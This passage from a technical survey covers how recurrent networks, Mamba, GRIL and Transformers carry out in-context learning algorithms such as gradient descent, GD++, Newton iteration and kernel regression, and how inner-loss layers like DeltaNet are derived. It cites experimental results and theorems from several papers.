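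The construction stores the state matrix of linear attention entry by entry in the recurrent units. For $d$-dimensional tokens, $d^2$ units have decay 1, so they retain all past inputs. The input gate sends each of these units the product of one entry of the value and one entry of the key, so together they accumulate $S_t = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. Another $d$ units have decay 0 and hold only the current query. The output gate multiplies each entry of $S_t by the matching entry of the query, and $D$ sums the products to give exactly $S_t q_t$.

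For the tripling list from the introduction (2 → 6, 5 → 15, 4 →), two units are enough. The memory unit holds $2 \cdot 6 = 12$ after the first pair and $12 + 5 \cdot 15 = 87$ after the second. The query unit then holds 4, and the output gate multiplies the two values to give $87 \cdot 4 = 348$. A readout weight of $1/29$ scales this to 12. As in linear attention, a trained network would have to use the same readout weight for every list.

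The full construction needs $d^2 + d$ units, but Zucchet and colleagues also found a version that needs only $d(d+1)/2 + d$. The output of linear attention depends on the key and query matrices only through their product, so if the value matrix is invertible, one can make the keys equal to the values and adjust the queries to compensate. The state matrix is then symmetric, so half of its off-diagonal entries are redundant.

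The number of weights is a bigger problem. Each of the output gate's two matrices has $d^2$ rows and $d^2 + d$ columns, so the network has on the order of $d^4$ parameters, compared with $3d^2$ for linear attention. With $d = 100$, that is about 200 million weights, nearly all of them zero, instead of 30,000. With a gate like Mamba's, in which the query multiplies the memory units directly without passing through the state, the count falls to the order of $d^3$.

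### Whether training finds the construction

Zucchet and colleagues first trained a gated network with 100 hidden units to imitate a linear-attention layer with random weights and four-dimensional tokens. After training, they could remove 86 units without changing the network's function, because all the weights into or out of those units were zero. The remaining 14 units, ten with decay 1 and four with decay 0, are exactly what the compact construction requires for $d = 4$. A linear map could recover the accumulated key–value products almost perfectly from the units with decay 1, and the queries from those with decay 0.

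They also compared the two networks outside the training data. Both respond to a single token with a polynomial in its entries, and the two networks' coefficients were nearly identical. However, training found the solution reliably only when the network had about twice as many units as the construction uses.

This test trained the network to reproduce attention, so it shows that training can find the construction, but not that it would do so without that target. The second test used in-context regression, with twelve examples and three-dimensional inputs and targets. The trained network reached a loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for one gradient step with the best learning rate and 0.5 for always predicting zero. The three coefficients that matter for the first output were also close, at about 0.0682 in the network and 0.0676 in the gradient step, and the others were negligible.

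The network also used fewer units than a full copy of linear attention would. A gradient step needs only 12 units, nine for the products of inputs and targets and three for the query. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the network's size, its loss fell to that of the gradient step at about 12 units, whereas the compact construction for general six-dimensional tokens has 27.

The same gated architecture can implement linear attention, but it learned a different method on another task. Each sequence contained eight pairs of symbols, and the network had to recall the partner of one of them. The network used one memory unit for each possible answer, which stored a number identifying the symbol paired with that answer. The output gate computed the squared difference between each stored number and the query's number, and the network chose the answer with the smallest difference. This method needs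 far fewer units than linear attention, which would store a matrix of associations, but it works only because no symbol occurs in more than one pair.

### LSTMs and GRUs

Older recurrent networks also multiply signals. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, updates a memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$ by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

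The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1. All four depend on the current token and the previous output. A single LSTM layer can approximate linear attention to any accuracy. The product $g_t \odot \tilde c_t$ multiplies values by keys, $f_t = 1$ preserves the sum, and $o_t$ supplies the query.

These settings are very specific, though. The weights on the previous output must be zero, most signals must stay small enough that the sigmoid and tanh functions are almost linear, and a later layer must scale the signals back up. Training did not find these settings. When Zucchet and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate linear attention, the LSTMs did about as well as gated recurrent units (GRUs), which cannot represent it.

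The GRU, a simpler design from 2014, has only one state:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t .$$

For a GRU to write the product of a key and a value into its state, the update gate $z_t$ would have to supply one factor and the candidate state $\tilde h_t$ the other. But $z_t$ also determines how much of the old state is kept, so each new product would erase part of the sum by an amount that depends on the new token. Stacking more GRU layers does not help.

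Experiments with the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a modern linear RNN with a gate only at its output, confirmed that multiplication matters. Adding an input gate made it much better at imitating attention and at in-context regression. Replacing the gates with an ordinary MLP of the same size made it much worse at both.

But a network can learn well in context without resembling attention. Among the non-linear networks, GRUs did best on the regression task, even though they resemble attention least. With enough parameters, they and the other non-linear networks had a lower error than one step of gradient descent. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that these networks run a more sophisticated algorithm, but did not identify it.

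### GRIL: a recurrent layer designed for the gradient step

All these regression experiments used tokens that already paired each input with its target. Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, designed a recurrent layer that forms the pairs itself and needs far fewer parameters. They call it GRIL, for Gradient-based Recurrent In-context Learner. Inputs and targets arrive as alternating tokens, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, each with $f$ entries. The layer looks at them through a window of three tokens that moves two tokens at a time, so at each step it sees $(x_t, y_t, x_{t+1})$. It then computes

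$$Z_t = Z_{t-1} + y_t x_t^\top, \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = \beta\, Z_t\, x_{t+1}.$$

With $\beta = \eta/N$ for $N$ examples, this is the one-step construction starting from zero. The layer writes the products directly into a matrix, so it has only on the order of $f^2$ parameters, the same order as the linear model it fits. A generic gated network needs on the order of $f^4$.

The window binds tokens together, which the first layer of von Oswald and colleagues' Transformers had to learn to do. Moving it by two tokens also avoids the false pairs that spoiled their few-shot test. A window that moved by one would also stop at $(y_{t-1}, x_t, y_t)$ and write $x_t y_{t-1}^\top$, a product of unrelated vectors. However, the designers must know in advance that inputs and targets alternate.

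In the trainable version, the layer learns which tokens in the window to multiply and which to use as the query. Tian and colleagues trained it from random weights on regression with ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples. Its loss was 0.206, compared with 0.207 for an exact gradient step, and the learned input, recurrent and output weights closely resembled the constructed ones. Removing either the window or the multiplication in the readout raised the loss to 0.414, about the same as always predicting zero without using the context.

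The result depended on the size of the window. A layer with a window of four or five tokens has access to the same three tokens and could ignore the rest, but training with these windows ended at a loss of 0.836, worse than predicting zero. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a failure of optimisation rather than a limit on what the layer can represent. Training therefore recovered the gradient step only when the architecture fitted it closely. They acknowledge that the inner learning algorithm is "built in by construction rather than emerging implicitly from training". GRIL shows that a linear recurrent network can contain such an algorithm in a compact form, but it is weak evidence that ordinary recurrent networks develop one.

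For several gradient steps, each layer keeps a second sum, $\tilde Z_t = \sum_{i \le t} x_i x_i^\top$, and the fitted model changes from layer to layer by

$$W_\ell = W_{\ell-1} - \frac{\eta}{t}\,\big(W_{\ell-1} \tilde Z_t - Z_t\big).$$

Both sums cover only the examples seen so far, so every position takes true gradient steps on its own loss. This avoids the bias that a causal mask introduces into stacked linear-attention layers. Trained GRILs with two, three and four layers reached losses of 0.141, 0.111 and 0.092. Like the deeper linear-attention networks, they did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps (0.156, 0.132 and 0.118). Here, though, they did not do quite as well as GD++ (0.108, 0.088 and 0.076).

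### One update per batch or one per example

GRIL leaves its implicit model at zero until the readout, then takes one gradient step on all the examples together. DeltaNet and Longhorn, two other recurrent layers, instead use forms of online gradient descent. Tian and colleagues prefer the batch step because the order of the examples should not affect the answer, and because the gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the gradient from all of them. To compare the two schedules outside a neural network, they ran both on 1,000 regression tasks with tuned learning rates. The table also includes their results for a single step and for the trained layer.

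| Method | Passes over the ten examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 0.411 |
| One batch gradient step | 1 | 0.207 |
| Trained one-layer GRIL | 1 | 0.206 |
| Online gradient descent, ten updates | 1 | 0.160 |
| Batch gradient descent, ten updates | 10 | 0.105 |

After ten updates each, batch gradient descent reaches a loss of 0.105 and the online method 0.160. But every batch update uses all ten examples, so the batch method has gone through the data ten times and the online method only once. After a single pass, the online method has a lower loss than the one batch step that a GRIL layer can take. Trained one-layer DeltaNets likewise reached losses between 0.154 and 0.158. Tian and colleagues accept that DeltaNets predict better here, and argue that a loss below 0.207 is a sign of a different algorithm. That is correct, but it also means that GRIL is less accurate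 because it matches gradient descent so closely.

They also trained GRIL on WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles. It reached a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 16.77, compared with 15.77 for a Mamba-2 model of similar size. This result shows only how well GRIL predicts text. The gradient-descent analysis does not cover the language model, because text does not alternate between inputs and targets and the model's decay depends on the input.

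### How well Mamba learns in context

Mamba was not designed around gradient descent, so it better tests whether the result extends to widely used recurrent networks. Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained Mamba models and Transformers from scratch on a range of in-context tasks. Mamba matched the Transformers on linear regression with 20-dimensional inputs, on regression with only three relevant inputs, and on predicting the outputs of small random neural networks. It was worse at learning decision trees.

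The two architectures differed most on two other tasks. In sparse parity, the target is the product of two unknown entries of a vector of ten numbers, each 1 or −1. Mamba solved this with as few as two layers, while Transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than chance. In the other task, the models had to retrieve vectors from a list of 32 key–value pairs. Transformers did this almost perfectly, but Mamba failed. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited size of Mamba's state.

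They also tested which parts of Mamba matter. Its predecessor, S4, uses the same recurrence coefficients for every input, and it did much worse than Mamba on linear regression. Putting S4's fixed recurrence inside a Mamba block, which has multiplicative gates elsewhere, removed most of the gap. For this task, having multiplicative interactions somewhere in the block seems to matter more than having an input-dependent recurrence. The two S4 models also arrange their layers differently, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the gates. On harder tasks, such as decision trees, the input-dependent recurrence clearly improved performance further.

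These experiments measured only errors, so they do not show how Mamba solves the tasks. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, likewise found that Mamba closely matches Transformers on simple functions and language tasks. They add that Mamba appears to optimise its internal representations incrementally. This hints at the mechanism but does not identify the algorithm, because many algorithms improve an answer step by step.

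Poor results can be equally hard to interpret. Without an added linear projection, the Mamba baselines that Tian and colleagues trained on their regression task had losses of at least 0.41, no better than predicting zero. Park and colleagues succeeded with larger models and longer training, so these losses probably reflect the training set-up rather than a limit of the architecture.

### Theorems about Mamba's mechanism

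Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved what a one-layer Mamba learns on noiseless linear regression. In Mamba, the current token determines how the layer writes to its state and how it reads from it, so the layer can form the same products as linear attention. Jiang and colleagues started the matrices that control writing and reading from random values and trained them by gradient descent. They fixed the rate of forgetting so that the state loses half its content over $N$ examples. With high probability, training then converges to a layer whose state, seen through the trained readout, follows

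$$\tilde h_i = \alpha\, \tilde h_{i-1} + (1 - \alpha)\,\beta\, y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha = 2^{-1/N},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that depends on $N$ and the input dimension $d$. The prediction is $x_q^\top \tilde h_N$, up to one more factor of $\alpha$.

They call this a variant of online gradient descent, because the state moves a small way towards $\beta y_i x_i$ with every example. Online gradient descent on the regression loss would multiply $x_i$ by the current prediction error. This update doesn't use the prediction error, so the state keeps moving even when it already predicts the target correctly. The final state is a weighted sum of the products $y_i x_i$, in which the oldest example counts about half as much as the newest. The procedure is therefore closer to the single batch step of linear attention than the name suggests. The theorem also bounds the loss by $3d(d+1)/(2N)$. Predicting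 zero gives a loss of $d/2$, so the bound is informative only with more than $3(d+1)$ examples.

Jiang and colleagues explain S4's weakness in the same terms. S4 outputs a sum of past tokens with fixed coefficients, so it cannot adapt to a new $w$. This argument applies to the recurrence alone, but gates outside it can supply the missing products, as in the hybrid block that Park and colleagues tested.

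Gates can also change what the layer learns. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, studied targets of the form $y = g(b^\top x)$ plus noise, where $g$ is a fixed polynomial and the direction $b$ changes with each context. In their simplified Mamba layer, the gate depends on the target, and the layer computes approximately

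$$\sum_{i} \sigma(y_i/\rho + c)\; y_i\, \phi(x_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\rho$ and $c$ are fixed numbers, and $\phi(x)$ contains the inputs and their pairwise products. Without the gate, this would be the usual sum of linear attention.

Suppose that $g(z) = (z^3 - 3z)/\sqrt{6}$ and the inputs are normally distributed. The target is then uncorrelated with $z$ and $z^2$, so the ungated sum averages to zero and carries no information about $b$. When $c$ is strongly negative, the sigmoid behaves like an exponential, so $\sigma(y/\rho + c)\,y$ contains $y$, $y^2$ and higher powers of $y$. The square of the target correlates with $z^2$, because the largest targets of either sign occur where $|z|$ is large. The gated sum can therefore recover the direction $b$ from the examples, and an MLP after the layer applies $g$.

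Oh and colleagues call this test-time feature learning. If $b$ is nonzero in only $r$ of the input coordinates, the number of examples that the layer needs grows roughly as $r^6$ when $g$ is an even function and as $r^3$ otherwise, whatever the degree of $g$. In earlier results for linear Transformers, the exponent grew with the degree. One can still describe the gated sum as a gradient step from zero, but the step weights each example according to its target.

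The proof depends on a tailored training procedure that fixes the gate's parameters in advance, trains the rest of the Mamba layer for a single step, and then trains the MLP. In experiments with standard architectures, a 12-layer Mamba and a six-layer Transformer both beat kernel regression, even when the kernel method received only the $r$ relevant coordinates. This would be expected if the networks learned features from the context, but Oh and colleagues did not examine the trained networks for the mechanism in their theorem.

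Both theorems also leave out Mamba's ability to choose what to forget. Jiang and colleagues fixed the forgetting rate, and Oh and colleagues chose parameters that make forgetting negligible. This suits regression, where old examples are as useful as new ones, but not text, where much of the context soon becomes irrelevant. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026), Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues compared linear recurrent networks on artificial grammars with distracting symbols, and found that gating and rapid forgetting improve recall. In Mamba, a token that writes strongly to the state also erases more of what was there. Neither theorem addresses how a trained Mamba uses this link between writing and erasing when it learns from a context.

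## Which algorithm the trained networks run: gradient descent and its rivals

Suppose a prompt contains 40 noiseless examples of a linear rule in 20 dimensions. Gradient descent with enough steps, Newton's method and the least-squares formula all recover the rule exactly, so they make the same prediction for every query. A network that also predicts correctly could be running any of these algorithms or a different one. To find out which, researchers have to compare the network with each algorithm where the algorithms' predictions differ, for example before they have converged, on noisy data, or on prompts unlike those in training.

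*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) searches for such disagreements. It alters the examples in a prompt to distort the prediction of either a Transformer or ordinary least squares, then gives the altered prompt to the other. The two no longer agreed on these prompts. When the attack changed the inputs, attacks on least squares transferred better to Transformers than attacks on Transformers did to least squares. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* notes that such attacks also transfer poorly between Transformers trained from different random seeds. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore agree on ordinary prompts but compute different functions on others.

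### Newton's method

Least squares has to invert the matrix $G = XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. Newton's iteration starts from a rough estimate $M_0$ of the inverse and improves it by

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k G M_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I - M_{k+1}G = (I - M_k G)^2 .$$

Each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining error, whereas each step of gradient descent with a constant learning rate multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose the first gradient step leaves 90% of the error in some direction. Gradient descent needs 64 steps in total to reduce it to about 0.1%. Newton's method, starting from the result of the first step, needs six iterations, because squaring 0.9 six times gives $0.9^{64}$. In general, $k$ iterations from this start give exactly the same prediction as $2^k$ gradient steps. The two methods can therefore be distinguished by how quickly the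 error falls from layer to layer, but not by the predictions at a single layer.

Fu, Chen and colleagues measured this rate in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a 12-layer softmax Transformer on 20-dimensional regression with up to 40 examples, froze it, and fitted a new linear readout to each layer. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, gave errors most similar to each layer's. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some single layers adding hundreds of steps.

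The gap between the Transformer and gradient descent widened in a second experiment, which used badly conditioned data. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, in directions that changed with every sequence. The Transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations, as it had on well-conditioned data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. Because the directions changed, a fixed preconditioner could not have closed this gap.

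The evidence for Newton's method specifically is weaker. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also improved at a similar rate per iteration to the network's per layer, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. Their construction needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ Newton iterations. A 12-layer network built that way could perform only four iterations, far fewer than 21, so the trained network must work differently.

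An LSTM trained on the same task did not improve from layer to layer. Its error was similar to that of five Newton iterations, but it fitted recent examples better than early ones, as online gradient descent does. Newton's method treats all examples alike, so the similar error did not show that the LSTM was running it.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two linear-attention layers are enough for one Newton iteration on any square matrix, and that one layer is enough if the matrix is symmetric, as $G$ is. With MLPs added, such a network can also run Newton's method for logistic regression. For an error of $\epsilon$, its depth needs to grow only as $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$, but its width grows as $1/\epsilon^8$.

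They also trained linear-attention networks with one to six layers on ten-dimensional regression with 50 examples. The outputs fell between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version, which cubes the error instead of squaring it. The highest power of the input matrix that each method can reach explains this order. Two linear-attention layers can reach the ninth power, two Newton iterations the seventh, and two third-order iterations the seventeenth. But this is only an upper limit on what the network can compute, and does not show that the network inverts a matrix.

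When Giannou and colleagues moved one coordinate of the query beyond its training range, the networks' outputs stopped following the linear rule. Newton's iteration would have continued to follow it, because its estimate of the inverse does not depend on the query. The networks may have deviated because their architecture has no attention mask, so an extreme query can distort the sums over the context. Vladymyrov and colleagues' theorem that the output is linear in the query assumes that attention ignores the query token.

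### One update with two names

Fu and colleagues used plain gradient descent as their comparison, but von Oswald and colleagues had already found that it converges too slowly to describe their own deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed GD++ instead, which converges at a second-order rate, and Fu and colleagues cite the proof of that rate as support for their own view. The two groups can therefore agree on how fast the algorithm converges but disagree about what to call it.

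Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, extracted such an update directly from trained weights. They trained linear-attention networks to fill in a missing two-by-two block of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank ten. Regression is a special case, in which the missing entry is the query's target. The matrices were badly conditioned (condition numbers around 1,000). After pruning each layer to one head and rounding its weights, they could describe the layer with three numbers. The resulting rule reproduced the network's activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference of less than 0.0006 per entry. This is better evidence than a matching error curve because it covers the intermediate results as well as the answer.

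The rule they found is GD++, extended from a single missing number to a missing block. Von Oswald and colleagues had interpreted GD++ as preconditioned gradient descent, while Lutz and colleagues compare its conditioning step to the Newton–Schulz method, another name for the iteration above. Both descriptions fit, since one part of the update makes the inputs better conditioned and the other takes a gradient-like step with them. Lutz and colleagues also object that gradient descent changes parameters, whereas a Transformer only transforms data. But for squared error, changing the targets has the same effect on the loss as changing the weights, so this objection does not lead to different predictions. The learned step sizes do lead to a different prediction, because they suit the largest singular values typical of the training data, so the rule should become unstable on much larger inputs.

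### Noise that varies between contexts

In Mahankali and colleagues' setting, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ was fixed, so the best penalty for regularised least squares was the same in every context. Vladymyrov and colleagues made the problem harder by drawing a new noise level for each sequence and not revealing it to the network. They trained linear-attention networks with one to seven layers on sequences of 20 ten-dimensional examples.

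Restricting the weight matrices to diagonal ones reduces each layer to four numbers. Two of them give GD++. The third rescales the targets:

$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega \sum_j y_j^2\Big)\, y_i, \qquad \omega < 0 .$$

Noise makes the targets larger on average, so the layer shrinks its prediction more when the data are probably noisy. The optimal predictor also shrinks more with noise. For $n$ examples with standard normal inputs, it multiplies the least-squares solution by roughly $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, which for 20 examples is 0.95 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.44 at $\sigma = 5$. The fourth number mixes information about the targets into the inputs. In a simplified two-layer case, this multiplies the next gradient step by $1 + \omega' \sum_i r_i^2$, where $r_i$ are the errors that remain after a least-squares fit. Because $\omega'$ is negative, more noise leads to a smaller step. The full update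 also carries earlier gradients forward, somewhat like momentum.

Without these additions, networks limited to GD++ did about as well as regularised least squares with one constant penalty for all sequences. When the range of noise levels was wide, unrestricted networks with four or more layers beat a version of regularised least squares that estimated the noise in each sequence by a standard formula. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a version with two further tuned constants. An iterative version of the standard estimate needed about 100 gradient steps to converge.

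Vladymyrov and colleagues explained what each term can do in simplified cases, but not how a seven-layer network combines the terms. When the noise level varied continuously, the diagonal networks had about the same loss as networks with full matrices, but Vladymyrov and colleagues believe the two kinds are not equivalent. When both were trained only on noise levels 1 and 3, the full networks did better on those levels and worse on others.

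Doubling every target in the prompt would distinguish the noise-adapting update from its rivals without access to the weights. The prediction doubles under gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton's iteration and least squares with a fixed penalty. It should less than double under the noise-adapting update, which treats larger targets as a sign of noise.

### Retrieval by similarity

An induction head does not fit a model at all. It finds earlier items that resemble the current one and predicts what followed them. For sequences of vectors, von Oswald and colleagues write its prediction as

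$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \alpha_i\, s_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, s_i^\top s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} \exp(\beta\, s_j^\top s_t)} .$$

When $\beta$ is very large, only the best match counts. Softmax attention is a form of kernel smoothing, also called Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives this from the fact that, for vectors of length one, a larger dot product means a smaller distance. Softmax attention therefore weights each value by a Gaussian function of the distance between its key and the query.

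Retrieval works badly in high dimensions because good matches are rare. Von Oswald and colleagues kept the ratio of context length to dimension constant as the dimension grew. If this ratio is four and past observations point in random directions, the best match among 16 past observations in four dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the current observation. The best among 240 in 60 dimensions would reach only about 0.35. Because the matrix in their linear systems preserves angles, the observation that followed a poor match is an equally poor prediction of the next one.

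Least squares does not need a close match, because every past transition contains information about the same matrix. For ordinary regression with a fixed number of examples per dimension and the best penalty, the theoretical error of least squares does not depend on the dimension. The error of kernel regression generally grows exponentially with dimension. In von Oswald and colleagues' simulations, kernel regression deteriorated with dimension even when they chose the best $\beta$ each time, while regularised least squares hardly changed and was always better. This explains why training should favour least squares on such data. The evidence that it did is that the trained networks' later softmax layers could be replaced by linear ones with little loss.

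The argument does not carry over directly to discrete symbols, which recur exactly. If each symbol is a one-hot vector, $\sum_i s_i s_i^\top$ counts how often each symbol has occurred. Unregularised least squares then outputs the frequency with which each symbol has followed the current one. An induction head that attends only to exact matches outputs the same frequencies, so the two algorithms make identical predictions on such data.

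Other tasks favour retrieval. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error on a regression task where the answer depends on a single token, whereas linear attention does not. According to *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024), softmax attention can widen or narrow the window from which it draws examples. Rescaling the scores of linear attention does not have this effect, because it leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

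The order of the examples can also reveal a difference that independent examples hide. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression in which neighbouring inputs resemble each other. For linear attention with weak correlations and an independent query, $\ell$ examples are worth only

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

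independent ones, where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $k_2$ measures the correlation (it equals 1 for independent inputs). If the correlation fades over about five positions, $k_2$ is roughly 5, so 100 noiseless examples are worth about 20. When the query also resembled the latest examples, every architecture they tested improved, but softmax attention gained much more than linear attention. They suggest that softmax can concentrate on the most informative tokens, while linear attention compresses the whole context into summary statistics.

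### Kernel gradient descent for classification

Retrieval and gradient descent overlap in classification too. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained single attention layers on contexts of 100 labelled points on a sphere. Each point belonged to the nearest of five class vectors, which changed between contexts and were never shown to the network. The linear layer closely matched one gradient step on the classification loss.

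The softmax layer mostly matched a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a linear model to features of the inputs instead of the raw inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, the step sums the examples' labels, weighted by each example's closeness to the query. Softmax also divides by the total closeness, which amounts to a smaller learning rate when many examples lie near the query.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the effects of the kernel width and the adaptive learning rate separately. With the best kernel width and a constant learning rate, kernel gradient descent was nearly as accurate as the softmax layer, but it was less confident and had a higher loss. A softmax layer with a fixed, poorly chosen width gained little from its adaptive learning rate.

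The resulting formula is a weighted average of labels multiplied by a constant, so "kernel gradient descent" and "retrieval by similarity" describe the same calculation, as they do for a single regression layer. Much of that formula is built into softmax attention, so training mainly has to find a suitable width and step size. Even so, while most trained layers attended to the examples nearest the query and copied their labels, some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

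### Several mechanisms in one architecture

Training conditions can also determine whether a network learns from its context or only identifies a task it has memorised. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer softmax Transformer on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains over ten symbols. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends on the previous symbol.

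When trained on few chains, the network memorised them. It averaged information about neighbouring symbols into a "task vector" that identified the chain, and a later MLP used the vector to retrieve that chain's probabilities. With more than about 94 chains, it developed an induction head instead, which also worked on new chains. Further training replaced the induction head with the memorising circuit, but Gibson and colleagues estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains the network would keep the induction head indefinitely.

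To test the mechanism, they replaced the task vector from a sequence of chain A with one from chain B. The network then predicted by the rules of chain B, although its input still came from chain A. They also replaced the signal through individual connections with its average, which identified the components each circuit needs.

The boundary at 94 chains depended on which circuit developed faster. Slowing the induction head's development roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. Near the threshold, some random seeds produced networks that soon formed an induction head, while others produced networks that had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. The architecture and the type of task are therefore not enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn.

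### Whether "preconditioned gradient descent" still predicts anything

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) concludes that the solvers found in regression studies are basically gradient descent, with one exception in Akyürek and colleagues' work. It argues that this is natural because attention computes the products of inputs that a gradient step needs. By contrast, *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists preconditioned gradient descent, Newton-type methods, a "debiased" gradient-descent predictor and regularised regression over shared features as separate findings.

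The broad label can cover all of these because a preconditioner that may depend on the context is almost unrestricted. Starting from zero, the gradient step points in the direction $g = \sum_i y_i x_i$. If $g$ is not zero, then for any weight vector $w$ an algorithm might produce, some preconditioning matrix $B$ satisfies $w = Bg$. Least squares therefore counts as a single preconditioned step, as do 21 Newton iterations and the retrieval of a memorised rule. Optimisation textbooks usually require $B$ to be symmetric and positive definite, but this excludes only weight vectors at an angle of 90 degrees or more to $g$.

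The label is informative once it specifies how $B$ arises. If training fixes $B$, multiplying all inputs by $c$ should multiply the predictions by $c^2$, and Zhang and colleagues' single-layer networks behave this way. If each layer takes one plain gradient step, the number of layers needed should grow in proportion to the condition number, but Fu and colleagues' results contradict this. Under GD++, the number of layers should instead grow with the logarithm of the condition number, and doubling the targets should double the predictions. Doubling the targets does not double the predictions under the update that Vladymyrov and colleagues extracted. All of these algorithms compute their answers from the examples in the prompt, so unlike Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuit, they can adapt to a rule that never occurred in training.

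## Layers designed to learn at inference time

Except in GRIL, any learning algorithm in the networks discussed so far had to arise during training. Designers can instead build one into a layer by choosing an inner loss, which measures how well the state matrix maps keys to values, and an update rule that reduces this loss as the layer processes its input. Ordinary training then sets only the slow weights around the fixed rule. Large released language models now contain such layers, but researchers disagree about whether the inner loss explains why the layers work.

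### An inner loss and an update rule

The recipe treats the state matrix $S$ as a small linear model with the key $k_t$ as its input and the value $v_t$ as its target. The simplest inner loss is the negative dot product $-v_t^\top S k_t$, which falls as the output $S k_t$ moves in the direction of $v_t$. Its gradient is $-v_t k_t^\top$, so one gradient step of size 1 adds $v_t k_t^\top$ to the state, which is linear attention. With the squared error $\frac12 \lVert v_t - S k_t \rVert^2$ and a step of size $\beta_t$, the update becomes

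$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Schlag and colleagues applied it to linear attention in 2021, and the resulting layer is now called DeltaNet. *MesaNet* and *MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derive many other recurrent layers in the same way.

| Layer | Inner loss | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v_t^\top S k_t$ | Gradient step: $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
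| Mamba-2 | $-v_t^\top S k_t + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{2}\lVert S \rVert^2$ | Gradient step: $S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $\frac12\lVert v_t - S k_t\rVert^2$ | Gradient step: $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | As DeltaNet | The same step, taken from the faded state $\gamma_t S_{t-1}$ |
| Longhorn | $\frac12\sum_j \beta_{t,j}(v_t - S k_t)_j^2 + \frac12\lVert S - S_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | Exact minimum |
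| Test-time training layers | $\lVert v_t - f_\theta(k_t)\rVert^2$ or a dot product, where $f_\theta$ may be a small neural network | Gradient steps on $\theta$, usually one per chunk of tokens |
| Titans | As test-time training | The same, with momentum |
| Mesa-layer | Weighted squared error on all pairs so far, plus a penalty | Exact minimum |

The forget factor $\gamma_t$ and the step size $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and most of these layers compute them from the current token.

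The choice of loss matters most when keys repeat. Suppose a key of length one arrives first with the value 3 and later with the value 5. Linear attention returns 8 for that key, because it adds the new value to the stored one. DeltaNet with $\beta_t = 1$ returns 5, because it subtracts the stored value before writing the new one. A mesa-layer without penalty or forgetting returns 4, the value with the smallest total squared error.

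"Learning" only loosely describes what linear attention does, because its inner loss, the negative dot product, has no minimum. Making $S$ larger in the right direction always lowers the loss further. The same sum $\sum v_i k_i^\top$ also results from one batch gradient step on the squared error, starting from zero, which is how von Oswald and colleagues interpreted it. An update formula alone therefore does not determine which loss a layer reduces.

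### The delta rule and the order of examples

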